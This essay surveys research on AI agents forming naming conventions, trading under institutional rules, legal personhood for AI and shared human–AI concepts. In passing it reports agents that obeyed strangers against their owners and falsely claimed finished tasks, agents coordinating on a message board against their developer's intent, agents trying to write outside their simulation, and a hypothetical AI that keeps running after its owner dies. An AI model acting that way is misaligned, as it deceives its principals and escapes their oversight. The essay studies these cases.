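Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Each population had 24 agents, all running the same model. The experimenters repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters as a name. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw only the results of its own last five meetings. The experimenters told each agent to maximise its points but did not mention a wider group.

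Two agents that each pick one of ten letters at random match a tenth of the time and lose 35 points on average. Once everyone uses the same letter, they gain 100 points every time. With only two letters, Q and M, an agent should pick the one it thinks its partner is more likely to pick. The tipping point is therefore 50 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the baker's token. Everyone picking Q and everyone picking M are both equilibria, and both earn the same points.

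The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Populations of every model came to agree on a single letter, and all except those of the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

The experimenters told each model to predict a player's next move, as an outside observer would, and then used the prediction as the move. Each prediction therefore helped establish or maintain the convention, whereas the alien that watches Christmas can predict it without affecting it. Each model was both a predictor and a participant, though it participated only by picking a letter.

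### A bias that appears in the third meeting

Each model's populations settled on certain letters more often than others. If the letters were interchangeable, each would have won about equally often. Sometimes the bias came from individual agents' initial preferences. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A before interacting with other agents, and the group always settled on A. But populations also favoured certain letters when individual agents showed no measurable preference at the start.

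Flint Ashery and colleagues traced one such bias in Llama 3.1, with agents choosing between the letters Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, agents picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. After one meeting, an agent nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it had not, so the two letters remained balanced. By the third meeting, M's share had risen to 56.3 per cent. The model responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. As more agents used M, others met it more often, and the bias grew.

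A developer who tests a single agent before it has interacted with any others would therefore miss the bias. But the developer could find it in a single agent by giving it the right histories, so the bias does not exist only at the level of the group.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up study of group size, in which simulated agents chose words with probabilities taken from real models. Larger groups had a stronger preference for one word, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the result is less like driving on the right, which could have turned out otherwise, because populations that start in the same conditions never settle on a different word.

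### How a minority can change the name

Once a population had agreed on a letter, the experimenters introduced committed agents that always used the other one. In a comparable experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention. For the models, the share needed ranged from 67 per cent with Llama 2 to 2 per cent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

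If agents chose letters only to maximise their points, a minority of 2 per cent should have made no difference, because an agent that expects 98 per cent of its partners to use the old letter scores best by using it too. The switch probably came from the model's bias towards the new letter. These conventions therefore depend partly on what agents have seen others do and partly on the model's biases.

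### Names outside the game

The naming game rewards agents for matching and gives them a short list of options. Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) studied less controlled settings in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*. They traced the names that agents coined in 2,557,395 messages, written by 44,845 agents or accounts across eight simulated towns, a public social network and 40 simple grid worlds.

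In every setting, agents coined many names, but few came into shared use. Agents tended to adopt names they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined the name. Shorter names were more likely to spread in the towns and on the social network. The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. Naming also surged after agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation.

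It is hard to tell from such records whether a name is arbitrary. Baronchelli gives examples from Emergence World, an experiment with eight small populations. In one world, "cold hands" became the agents' term for independent reviewers. In another, agents used "the ledger remembers" to warn that others could hold someone's earlier behaviour against them. A reader can partly guess what these phrases mean from their words, and other copies of the same model might have produced them anyway. The researchers ran each world only once, so they could not check.

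The follow-up experiments by Price and colleagues help with both problems. Agents introduced labels for objects that had no distinguishing features, so the labels could not simply have been descriptions. Independent populations also settled on different conventions, so the models' training had not fixed the outcome. This is good evidence that the conventions meet Lewis's requirement that an alternative would have worked equally well.

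However, *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) concludes that a word on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can last without gaining a settled meaning.

### Expecting or copying?

Lewis's definition also requires that agents follow the regularity because they expect others to. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. They studied agents that left messages on a small public wiki in June 2026. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but the wiki's records show what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

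The agents picked names and wordings roughly in proportion to how common these were on the page in front of them or in recent edits. If two in ten of the latest usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used "Scout" in theirs. Some agents wrote "R4" for the fourth round of a task and others wrote "#4". The researchers describe such choices with the formula

*P = a + (1 − a − b)s*,

where *P* is the probability of writing "R4" and *s* is its share of the uses already on the page. The number *a* is the chance of writing "R4" when the page contains only "#4", and *b* is the chance of the reverse. If *a* and *b* are both 0.05 and 60 per cent of the uses on the page are "R4", a newcomer writes "R4" 59 per cent of the time.

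An agent that wanted to match as many others as possible would always write "R4", the more common form. The agents on the wiki seem to have copied what they saw without working out what others would expect. The same kind of model describes how first names come in and out of fashion. A fashionable name is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because parents don't need to match one another.

Copying could also explain some of the naming game results. In the two-letter version, an agent's second choice was nearly always the letter its first partner had used. But these agents did have a reason to match, so "convention" fits the result better. Copying is less of a problem under Stotts's definition of institutions, which is based on copied behaviour, but a shared letter has no roles for agents to pass on.

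### The same agents under different rules

Institutions also have rules about who may do what, and when. Chupilkin (2026, *Artificial Institutions*) tested how much these rules matter by having the same agents trade under five sets of rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades between the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs, for a total gain of 120. Each agent knew its own value or cost but not the best outcome.

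| Rule of exchange | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per period | Buyers' share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed offer and the system matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 | under half |
| Agents arrive in turn and accept or post an offer | 71.5% | 2.42 | under half |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
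| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 | about half |

The side that posted the prices tended to make generous offers, so most of the gains went to the other side. Random pairing loses some gains because a buyer who values the good highly may be paired with a seller whose costs are high. Even if all agents had offered their true value or cost, pairs would have achieved only about 84 per cent of the possible gains on average. The remaining loss came from pairs who could both have gained from a trade but made incompatible proposals.

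The effect also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains with sealed offers but only 35 per cent when agents arrived in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 64 per cent with sealed offers and 81 per cent when agents arrived in turn.

The agents did not create these institutions, and the experiment cannot show whether they would have. They also could not break the rules. The program settled every trade, so no seller could take the money and keep the goods, and nobody could end up owing anything. The experiment shows that rules shape what agents achieve together, but it does not show whether agents recognise the obligations that come with a sale.

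### Had the models already learned the game?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that models in the naming game may be repeating what they learned in training. When they showed a model the instructions, it recognised the task as a coordination game, said that the best move after a success was to repeat it, and predicted rapid agreement.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) counter that the models misunderstood the situation. When asked, every model they tested answered that it was playing against a single partner. If each agent had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would not have agreed. A memorised result also could not explain why a few committed agents can overturn an established letter.

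The reply rebuts the claim that the models were acting out a known ending, but it doesn't rule out that human text influenced how they played. A model may well have learned from people that it helps to go along with a partner, and then used this habit in a group whose outcome nobody had written down. People also bring habits to a new group, and we would still say that the convention they form there is theirs. The large simulated populations support the critics better, because there the preferences the models acquired in training decided which word the group adopted.

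### Is anything at stake for the agents?

Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a regularity that members of a group maintain by rewarding or penalising one another, and that could have been different in a similar group. By this definition, a herd that always drinks at the only water source has a habit but not a norm. They propose three tests for a norm: whether behaviour becomes more uniform, whether the uniformity disappears when agents can no longer affect what matters to one another, and whether repeated runs end differently.

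By their standard, the naming game with 24 agents produces a norm, although the bias towards certain letters makes it a weak case. But the agents tried to match only because the experimenters told them to maximise their points. The game therefore shows that models can sustain a norm once someone gives them a *stake*, meaning something they act as if they care about, but not which norms they would form without being given one.

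Training may lead models to behave like people who have something at stake. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which six models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of them gave in to social pressure, such as having to vote by name instead of in secret, even though they had no reputation to lose.

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) makes the stronger objection that cooperation and the enforcement of norms exist only among agents that could gain by acting against the group. It calls AI agents "predictors, not parties", because a system trained to predict text about a quarrel loses nothing whichever side wins.

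Their experiment gives this view limited support. They put 540 agents, running on three models, into groups of four that each drew on a common stock. In one version, each agent began with a reserve of 50, paid 20 in each of eight periods and dropped out if its reserve ran out, so it had to take an average of at least 13.75 per period to last the game. The Claude agents took an average of 13.4, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt. None of the 540 agents was a free rider, compared with about 30 per cent of people in a different game. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the cooperative story in their instructions and ignored the real payoffs. But as they acknowledge, the program granted every request in full, so no agent could free-ride at another's expense.

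The objection also matters less for names than for duties. Two agents that need a common name for a tool have no conflict of interest, so neither has a reason to cheat. But a rule against using another agent's tool matters only if some agent would otherwise want to use that tool.

### Shared names and binding statuses

Both the naming game and the December study by Price and colleagues provide evidence of shared names, but not of shared statuses such as ownership. Ownership carries deontic powers, meaning rights and duties. If a file has an owner, other agents need permission to change it, and an agent that changes it without permission has broken a rule. An agent that calls a file "blue" when the rest of its group calls it "red" may be misunderstood, but it has not wronged anyone, because the word "blue" gives nobody any powers.

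The best evidence for statuses comes from an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents coordinated through a shared message board although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents' conventions came to bind the agents themselves. He calls this *self-transcendence*, meaning that individuals create an order by interacting and then treat it as if it came from outside, as people do with a queue. The agents used terms such as "owner" and "veto", and some treated these as reasons to act or hold back. One agent promised to take part in a task and then tried to delay. After another agent reminded it of its commitment, it decided in its written reasoning to keep its word.

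This is closer to a debt than to a shared letter, because one agent demanded that another do what it had promised. Grinbaum does not conclude that the group was a person or had legitimate authority. The group had no settled membership and no procedure for making decisions or answering for them. He also accepts that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

Grinbaum notes that the agents had also learned words like "owner" from human text. The same text contains many examples of people who keep a promise when reminded of it, so an agent could respond to the reminder as a person would even if the group had created no obligation. Some agents disobeyed, but people break promises too, so the disobedience doesn't show whether the group had created one.

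Experimenters could reduce the influence of human vocabulary by giving several separate populations of agents a meaningless mark to attach to files. Suppose agents in one population began leaving marked files alone, objected when others changed them, and let whoever had attached the mark permit changes. If other populations gave the mark different powers, or none, this would be good evidence that the agents had created a status of their own.

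## Can an AI system take part in human institutions?

A mark that gave one agent authority over a file would be a status the agents had created themselves. Human institutions already have statuses, and an AI system could take part in these institutions in four ways. It could record institutional facts, act for someone who holds a status, hold a status itself, or be one of the participants whose recognition keeps the institution going.

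Suppose a small company gives an AI agent access to its account with a stationery supplier and tells it to keep the office stocked with printer paper. Twenty boxes cost £400. This table shows how the answers to some basic questions depend on what the agent does:

| What the agent does | Who owns the paper? | Who owes the £400? | Whom can the supplier sue? | Whose acceptance matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
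| Records an order that a clerk placed | The company | The company | The company | People's |
| Places the order for the company | The company | The company | The company | People's, including their acceptance of orders placed by software |
| Buys the paper in its own name | The agent, if the law allowed it | The agent | The agent | People's, including their acceptance of the agent as a legal person |
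| Accepts the order on the supplier's side | The company | The company | The company | People's, and perhaps the agent's |

### Recording the debt

If a clerk places a £400 order and an AI agent only enters it in the accounts, the company owes £400 whatever the agent writes. Entering £4,000 by mistake would make the accounts wrong but wouldn't change the debt. The entry represents the debt, just as a blip on a computer disk represents money.

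Some records create the thing they record. In many countries, a company comes into existence when an official enters it in a register. If an AI system ran the register, its entry could create a company, but only because the law gives the registrar's entries that effect. The system would then be exercising the registrar's authority, not just keeping records.

### Ordering on the company's account

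When the agent places the order itself, the company is still the buyer. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, explains that the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws let software make contracts for people without treating the software as a person. If the agent orders 200 boxes by mistake, the law treats the mistake as the company's. Chesterman compares it to a slip of the pen, which still binds the writer.

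The supplier doesn't have to know what the agent was thinking, or whether it thinks at all. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (Linarelli, 2019) describes the *objective theory* of contract in English and American law, under which courts look at what the parties said and did, not at their private intentions. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that a contract would normally bind a person even if twenty bishops proved that he had meant something else by his words.

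*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) distinguishes *legal personhood*, the ability to hold rights and duties, from *legal agency*, the ability to create them by one's own actions. A newborn baby has legal personhood without legal agency, since it can inherit a house but can't sign a contract. The agent that orders paper is almost the reverse, because it can create debts but can't owe anything.

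### How well do agents act for people?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether AI agents could trade real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a budget of $100 and an agent that advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

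Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of these runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

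Participants saw the results of all four runs but didn't know which model had represented them. They rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Two or three dollars on a second-hand book is easy to overlook, but a company that ordered supplies every week through a weaker agent could lose a lot of money without noticing.

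The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and agreed in advance to honour the deals. Each agent represented one person and could assume that the others were entitled to sell what they advertised. Real agents often have to work out who is entitled to what.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test of AI agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a shared chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents often misjudged who had authority over them and whose property they were dealing with. Some obeyed people who were not their owners, even against their owners' interests, and some reported that they had finished tasks when they had not.

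Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the agents' lack of a *stakeholder model*, a representation of whom the agent serves, whom its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently or most urgently, though they refused some suspicious requests. The researchers were looking for failures and had not followed the software's security advice, so the study shows that such mistakes happen but does not measure how often.

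Applying a rule is a different ability from identifying the people it applies to. An agent may know exactly what an owner is allowed to do and still be wrong about who the owner is. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in every version of the car accident case, but the case file listed who everyone was.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders paper because a stranger told it to. The supplier sees an ordinary order from the company's account, so under the objective theory the company would probably have to pay. It is less clear who should ultimately bear the loss. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for an agent's mistake should lie with its owner, the person who made the request or the organisation that deployed it. Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". This is an exaggeration for the contract with the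 supplier, but a reasonable description of the dispute over who bears the loss.

### Could the agent own the paper itself?

One participant in Project Deal told her Claude agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5. It chose nineteen ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in its office on Claude's behalf. If someone threw them away, Claude would have no legal claim. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that wherever the law has ruled on this, it treats AI systems as objects and not as holders of rights and duties.

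AI agents can already behave in ways that would be lawful or unlawful for a person. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a start-up whose agents collect data from websites and may need to negotiate licences, buy data or sue a supplier who fails to deliver. Kolt calls such agents *de facto* subjects of law because they can comply with the law or break it, although no court can hold them liable.

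Usually a person or company is responsible for the agent, but that might not always be the case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it ordered paper and didn't pay, the supplier might have nobody to sue. The paper suggests making such a system a legal person, so that a court could rule against it and seize its funds.

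### Is the corporation a precedent?

People who propose legal personhood for AI often point out that companies already have it. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, describes companies as artificial agents that can own property, sign contracts, sue, and be punished for crimes. How good a precedent companies are depends on why they have this status. Chesterman summarises lawyers' three main theories.

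According to the *fiction* theory and the closely related *concession* theory, a corporation is a creation of the state. In 1819 the US Supreme Court described a corporation as "existing only in contemplation of law". If this is right, a legislature could also make an AI system a legal person, but that is not a reason to do so.

On the *aggregate* theory, "the company" is shorthand for people who have agreed to act together. An AI system has no members, so the corporation would not be a precedent for it.

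On the *realist* theory, a company has interests and makes decisions of its own. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into acts of the company. Kuipers gives the example of Apple firing its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. According to Fourie, the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who holds that every corporate act begins with some member and that a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. A realist could treat an AI system as similar to a company if it had stable goals and made its own decisions, but it might still not be a person. Kuipers says a corporation is not a person, partly because it has no conscience, and prefers to call it a "legal agent".

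Few people dispute that the law can give a status to something that isn't human, as it does to corporations. Chesterman argues that it should not do so for AI at present, because a company's decisions trace back to people, whereas an AI system with its own legal personality could protect its makers from liability. If a driverless car injured someone, for example, its manufacturer could tell the victim to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American advocacy institute, also objects that personhood would protect AI companies from liability.

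In 2017, the European Parliament raised the possibility of making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Hundreds of experts signed an open letter against the idea, and it disappeared from later EU proposals, according to *Tool or Colleague*, an essay that opposes personhood for AI.

One solution would be to make the agent hold money. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master could let a slave trade with, which limited the master's liability. If the purchasing agent had a fund of £300 and failed to pay for £400 of paper, the supplier would lose £100, so suppliers would want to check the fund before accepting an order. The agent might also copy itself and start again under a new name. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest a register that would tie each agent to a lasting identity.

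Penalties are less certain to change an agent's behaviour. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied a simulated town where every agent ran on a Grok model, and found that sanctions did not change what the sanctioned agents did next. Seizing the agent's fund would still compensate the supplier.

### Persons whom the law creates and persons whom it recognises

Alexander and colleagues think the debate often confuses two kinds of legal person. Companies have *fictional personhood*, which the law creates and can take away. Human beings are persons whether or not any law says so, and a woman would still be a person even if a parliament took away all her rights. The law only recognises her personhood, and international law calls this recognition *legal identity*.

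Alexander and colleagues apply this distinction to the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. If a parliament abolished that legal person, the river would still flow. They conclude that the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself.

Alexander and colleagues also disagree with Leibo and colleagues about ships. If a ship causes damage while its owner is abroad, a court can seize and sell it to cover the damage. Leibo and colleagues say the law here treats the ship as a person for practical reasons. Alexander and colleagues say the procedure only gives the court power over the property of absent owners. They cite an 1828 American case, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, in which nobody thought the wine was responsible for anything. Their reading seems right, and it weakens the argument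 for AI personhood. If a court can sell a ship without treating it as a person, it could perhaps seize the funds of an ownerless AI system in the same way.

### Does moral status depend on recognition?

Leibo and colleagues think communities confer all personhood, moral as well as legal. They describe it as a bundle of obligations, both the person's own and those others owe in return. Communities can give an entity only the useful parts of the bundle. For example, an AI agent could make contracts and face penalties without having a vote. On this view, it is pointless to ask whether an AI system *really* is a person. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh the related view that moral status grows out of social practices.

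This account works well for the power to buy paper, but the history of slavery is a serious objection to applying it to moral status. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status* points out that slavery was a stable institution for thousands of years. Many societies refused to recognise enslaved people as persons, but those people were still wronged. If everyone lost the concept of a legal person, companies would no longer exist, but whipping someone would still be wrong.

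Leibo and colleagues could reply that abolitionists wanted to change a norm, and that demands for reform are part of how norms work. But they could not say, as most people would want to, that slaveholders were mistaken about what enslaved people already were.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) follow the philosopher John Rawls in holding that a person is anyone with two capacities, one for a sense of justice and the other for a conception of a good life. Rawls calls persons "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning that their claims count without anyone having to grant them that standing. On this view, slaveholders were mistaken to deny that standing to the people they enslaved. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires feelings, so an AI system could in principle be a person without being able to suffer. They don't think any current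 system has these capacities. They also doubt that artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as humans, since artificial persons would need different things to go on existing and would cooperate for different reasons.

People's willingness to recognise an AI system is also an unreliable guide to its moral status. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes an experiment with 1,163 participants, whose moral concern for an AI system depended partly on whether it had a body and expressed emotion, both of which a company can add to a product. Schwitzgebel (2023) warns in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* that we may build systems whose moral status is unclear. If we gave them full rights, we might sacrifice important human interests for things that have no interests, and if we refused, we might do them a terrible wrong.

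A legislature could let an AI agent own paper even if stealing the paper could not wrong the agent. If an AI system did have moral status, a legislature could not remove that status by declaring the system to be property.

### Whose acceptance keeps the debt in existence?

Suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, which accepts the order on credit and sends the paper. Both agents have now treated £400 as owed, although no person has looked at the order. Are the agents helping to maintain the institution of debt, as a shopkeeper does when she gives credit?

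On Searle's theory, AI systems do not take part in human institutions unless they have real beliefs and intentions, because a system that only behaves as if it had them cannot join others in accepting a status. Searle can still explain why the £400 is owed. People accept a general rule that such orders create debts, and the rule covers orders that nobody looks at, just as a general rule about money covers the ten-dollar bill under the floorboards.

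On an equilibrium theory, what matters is how the agents behave and what others can expect from them. In the baker's village, a trader gains by accepting a token if more than 40 per cent of the others accept it. Suppose only a fifth of the human traders do, so the token is about to fail. Then AI agents that always accept it join the market. If they make up a quarter of the traders, the overall acceptance rate is

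*0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4*,

which is exactly the tipping point. With a few more agents, the baker gains by accepting tokens, and so do her human neighbours. The agents have rescued the currency, whether or not they understand what money is.

However, a vending machine also accepts coins reliably, and nobody thinks it recognises them as money. Equilibrium theorists can explain the difference with Lewis's account of convention. Shopkeepers stop taking a coin once they expect others to refuse it, but a vending machine keeps taking a coin withdrawn from circulation until someone adjusts the machine. To differ from the machine, an agent would have to start refusing tokens once it learned that other traders no longer took them. An experimenter could test this without knowing whether the agent has beliefs. An agent that passed would participate in the currency as well as predict what others do with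 it.

Contract law seems to favour the equilibrium theory, since courts already judge people by their words and behaviour. But Hand explained this by saying that words and behaviour "ordinarily accompany and represent a known intent". A follower of Searle could say that behaviour matters to a court only as evidence of intent, and that an agent without a mind has no intent. Linarelli accepts that the objective theory may have been meant to solve a problem of proof, but he doesn't think this prevents courts from using it to treat a sufficiently advanced AI system as a party to a contract.

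The equilibrium theory's standard is also hard to meet. Institutions need people to respect property and refuse unauthorised requests, as well as accept payment. Agents could help, for instance by refusing to trade with an agent that had lost its registration, as Leibo and colleagues suggest. But an agent does little to support ownership if it lets the most insistent speaker override the owner, as the agents' mistakes in *Agents of Chaos* show.

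As long as people and agents accept the same money, the two theories agree about which tokens are money. They would disagree if everyone in the village stopped accepting the tokens but the agents kept using them to buy electricity and computing time from one another. Guala would probably say that the tokens were still money because the agents used them as money. Searle would say that they stopped being money when the last person stopped accepting them, unless the agents had real intentions of their own. To spend an old token, a baker would only need to know whether an agent would sell her electricity for it.

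## Are institutional concepts a good model for sharing concepts between humans and AI?

A baker can trade with an AI agent without knowing what goes on inside it, as long as both accept the same tokens. Perhaps humans and AI systems could share other concepts in much the same way, including concepts of things that are not institutions. The argument for this proposal has four steps:

1. People share the concept of money even though their conceptions of it differ.
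2. They share it because they use the word in coordinated ways, defer to people who know more, and accept public correction.
3. An AI system can do all of this too.
4. Whatever is enough for sharing the concept of money is enough for sharing other concepts.

If all four are true, humans and AI systems could share concepts without having similar representations inside them.

The argument is a reconstruction from several writers' claims. Surveys by Guala and his colleagues show how much people's criteria for money differ, and social externalism explains how people could share the concept anyway. Deference and correction come from Putnam and Burge, and coordination comes from Lewis, but none of them says that the three together are enough for sharing a concept. Butlin argued that a chatbot could share a concept by deferring to the people it talks to. The reconstruction adds the step from money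 to all other concepts, which is the most doubtful part of the argument.

### Fitting in with a group's judgments

Developers usually try to align an AI system by training it on people's preferences or by giving it a document of principles. In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that both methods are based on a mistaken view of how people become aligned with one another. She argues that members of a group coordinate on shared judgments about what is acceptable, and keep revising these judgments through conversation, argument and formal institutions such as courts.

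A newcomer can work out a group's judgments by watching what people do and what they punish. Hadfield calls this ability *normative competence* and thinks AI systems need it more than any list of norms. During the COVID pandemic, for example, attitudes to masks changed so quickly that a model trained on one month's judgments would soon have been out of date.

She also compares a worker paid a dollar for each box carried across a room with a robot that gets the same reward. If a vase appears in the way, the robot may knock it over. The worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she can imagine how her employer and other people would react if she broke it.

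Hadfield's lab has been testing whether AI agents that pay special attention to punishment are better at detecting a group's *silly rules*, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. An agent can't infer such a rule from what would be useful, so it has to learn what the group enforces.

This is the best support for the proposal, because it suggests that an AI system could fit into human life without an inner copy of anyone's values. But it covers only judgments about what is acceptable, which communities largely decide for themselves, and gives no reason to think that the concept of a tree works this way. Hadfield also says that aligning an AI system with institutions is different from letting it participate in them. A system that predicts judgments well could have normative competence without taking part in making them, just as an agent can predict a jury's verdict without serving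 on the jury.

### Contracts and trees

The proposal works well for contracts. Suppose Dan asks an AI system whether his phone call about the fence created a contract, and it says no because nobody signed anything. A lawyer corrects it, and from then on it gives the right answer about other oral agreements. If it keeps learning in this way, it is hard to see what else it would need to share the concept. When a case is unclear, a court settles it, and lawyers and AI systems can follow the ruling to use the word in the same way again.

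Trees are different because everyone could be wrong about them. For centuries, people thought trees were made mostly of what they drew from the soil, but most of a tree's dry mass comes from carbon dioxide in the air. Likewise, if every person and every AI system mistook a plastic palm for a tree, it would still be plastic. No decision could make it a plant, whereas a community could decide to accept forged banknotes as money from now on.

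A word can also refer to different things for a person and an AI system even when both apply it in the same situations. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of photographs. As long as every wolf stood in snow and no other animal did, its answers would match people's. The paper connects this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three.

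Rane and colleagues conclude that using a common language is not enough to share concepts. They call for *concept alignment*, in which AI systems come to understand the world through the same concepts as people, and they think this must happen before we can align AI systems' values with ours.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that correction would expose the classifier's error as soon as someone showed it a husky in the snow, and that Putnam refers to elms without being able to recognise one. Both replies are right, but they depend on someone being able to examine the animals or the trees. If people deferred only to one another, their agreement about wolves would not be evidence about the animals themselves.

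### Do different minds find the same categories?

An AI system might not need a community to learn the concept of a tree. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*), most human concepts summarise the information about a thing that matters at a distance from it, and many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same summaries. For example, someone planning a path through a wood needs to know where the trunks are, but not the position of every cell in them.

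*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical version. Suppose one botanist sees only a tree's bark and another sees only its leaves. Both can tell that it is an oak, and once they know this, the bark tells them little more about the leaves. If *B* is the bark, *L* the leaves and *S* the species, then approximately

*P(B, L | S) = P(B | S) × P(L | S)*,

and either *B* or *L* alone is enough to work out *S*. When a variable meets both conditions, agents with different ways of describing the world can in principle translate each other's terms for it. They still have to find out which words refer to which variables, so even here they need some coordination.

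If the hypothesis is true, teaching a concept could be easy. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that people align on a concept when one passes a small seed to another, who develops it into the whole concept because both live in the same world. Seeing one or two avocados may be enough for someone to learn what an avocado is.

Some of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that AlphaZero's network learned to represent many concepts that human players use. However, AlphaZero and human players follow the same rules and have the same goal, so this is an unusually favourable case for shared concepts.

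The evidence from other models is mixed. Researchers had reported that more capable models represent the world in more similar ways. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the usual measures of similarity can rise just because the networks are bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, but models still tended to place the same things nearest to each other. For example, two models might both place "oak" next to "beech", but at different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that whether models seem to converge depends on the measure.

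Convergence probably also depends on what the minds have in common. The forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that minds trained on human data will converge on the concepts of money and promises as well as those of apples and chairs. This is plausible because the alien observer of Christmas would also need these concepts to predict what people do. Natural abstractions could therefore explain how a predictor acquires the concept of money, but not why money continues to exist.

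Natural abstractions explain better than institutions do why so many minds would have the concept of a tree at all. But convention still matters in borderline cases. No fact about plants determines exactly how tall a shrub must be to count as a tree, so an AI system would have to follow foresters' usage to agree with them about this.

### Pain

An AI system could learn to use the word "pain" as doctors and patients do, and it could defer to both. Not having felt pain need not prevent it from referring to pain, since people born unable to feel pain can still have true or false beliefs about other people's pain.

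But public correction is much weaker for pain than for contracts. A doctor can tell Burge's patient that he doesn't have arthritis in his thigh, but she can hardly tell him that his thigh doesn't hurt. And if a drug kept patients still during an operation and erased their memory of it, but didn't relieve their pain, everyone, including the patients, might later agree that the operation had been painless, and they would all be wrong. They couldn't all be wrong in this way about whether a currency they had accepted and spent for years was money.

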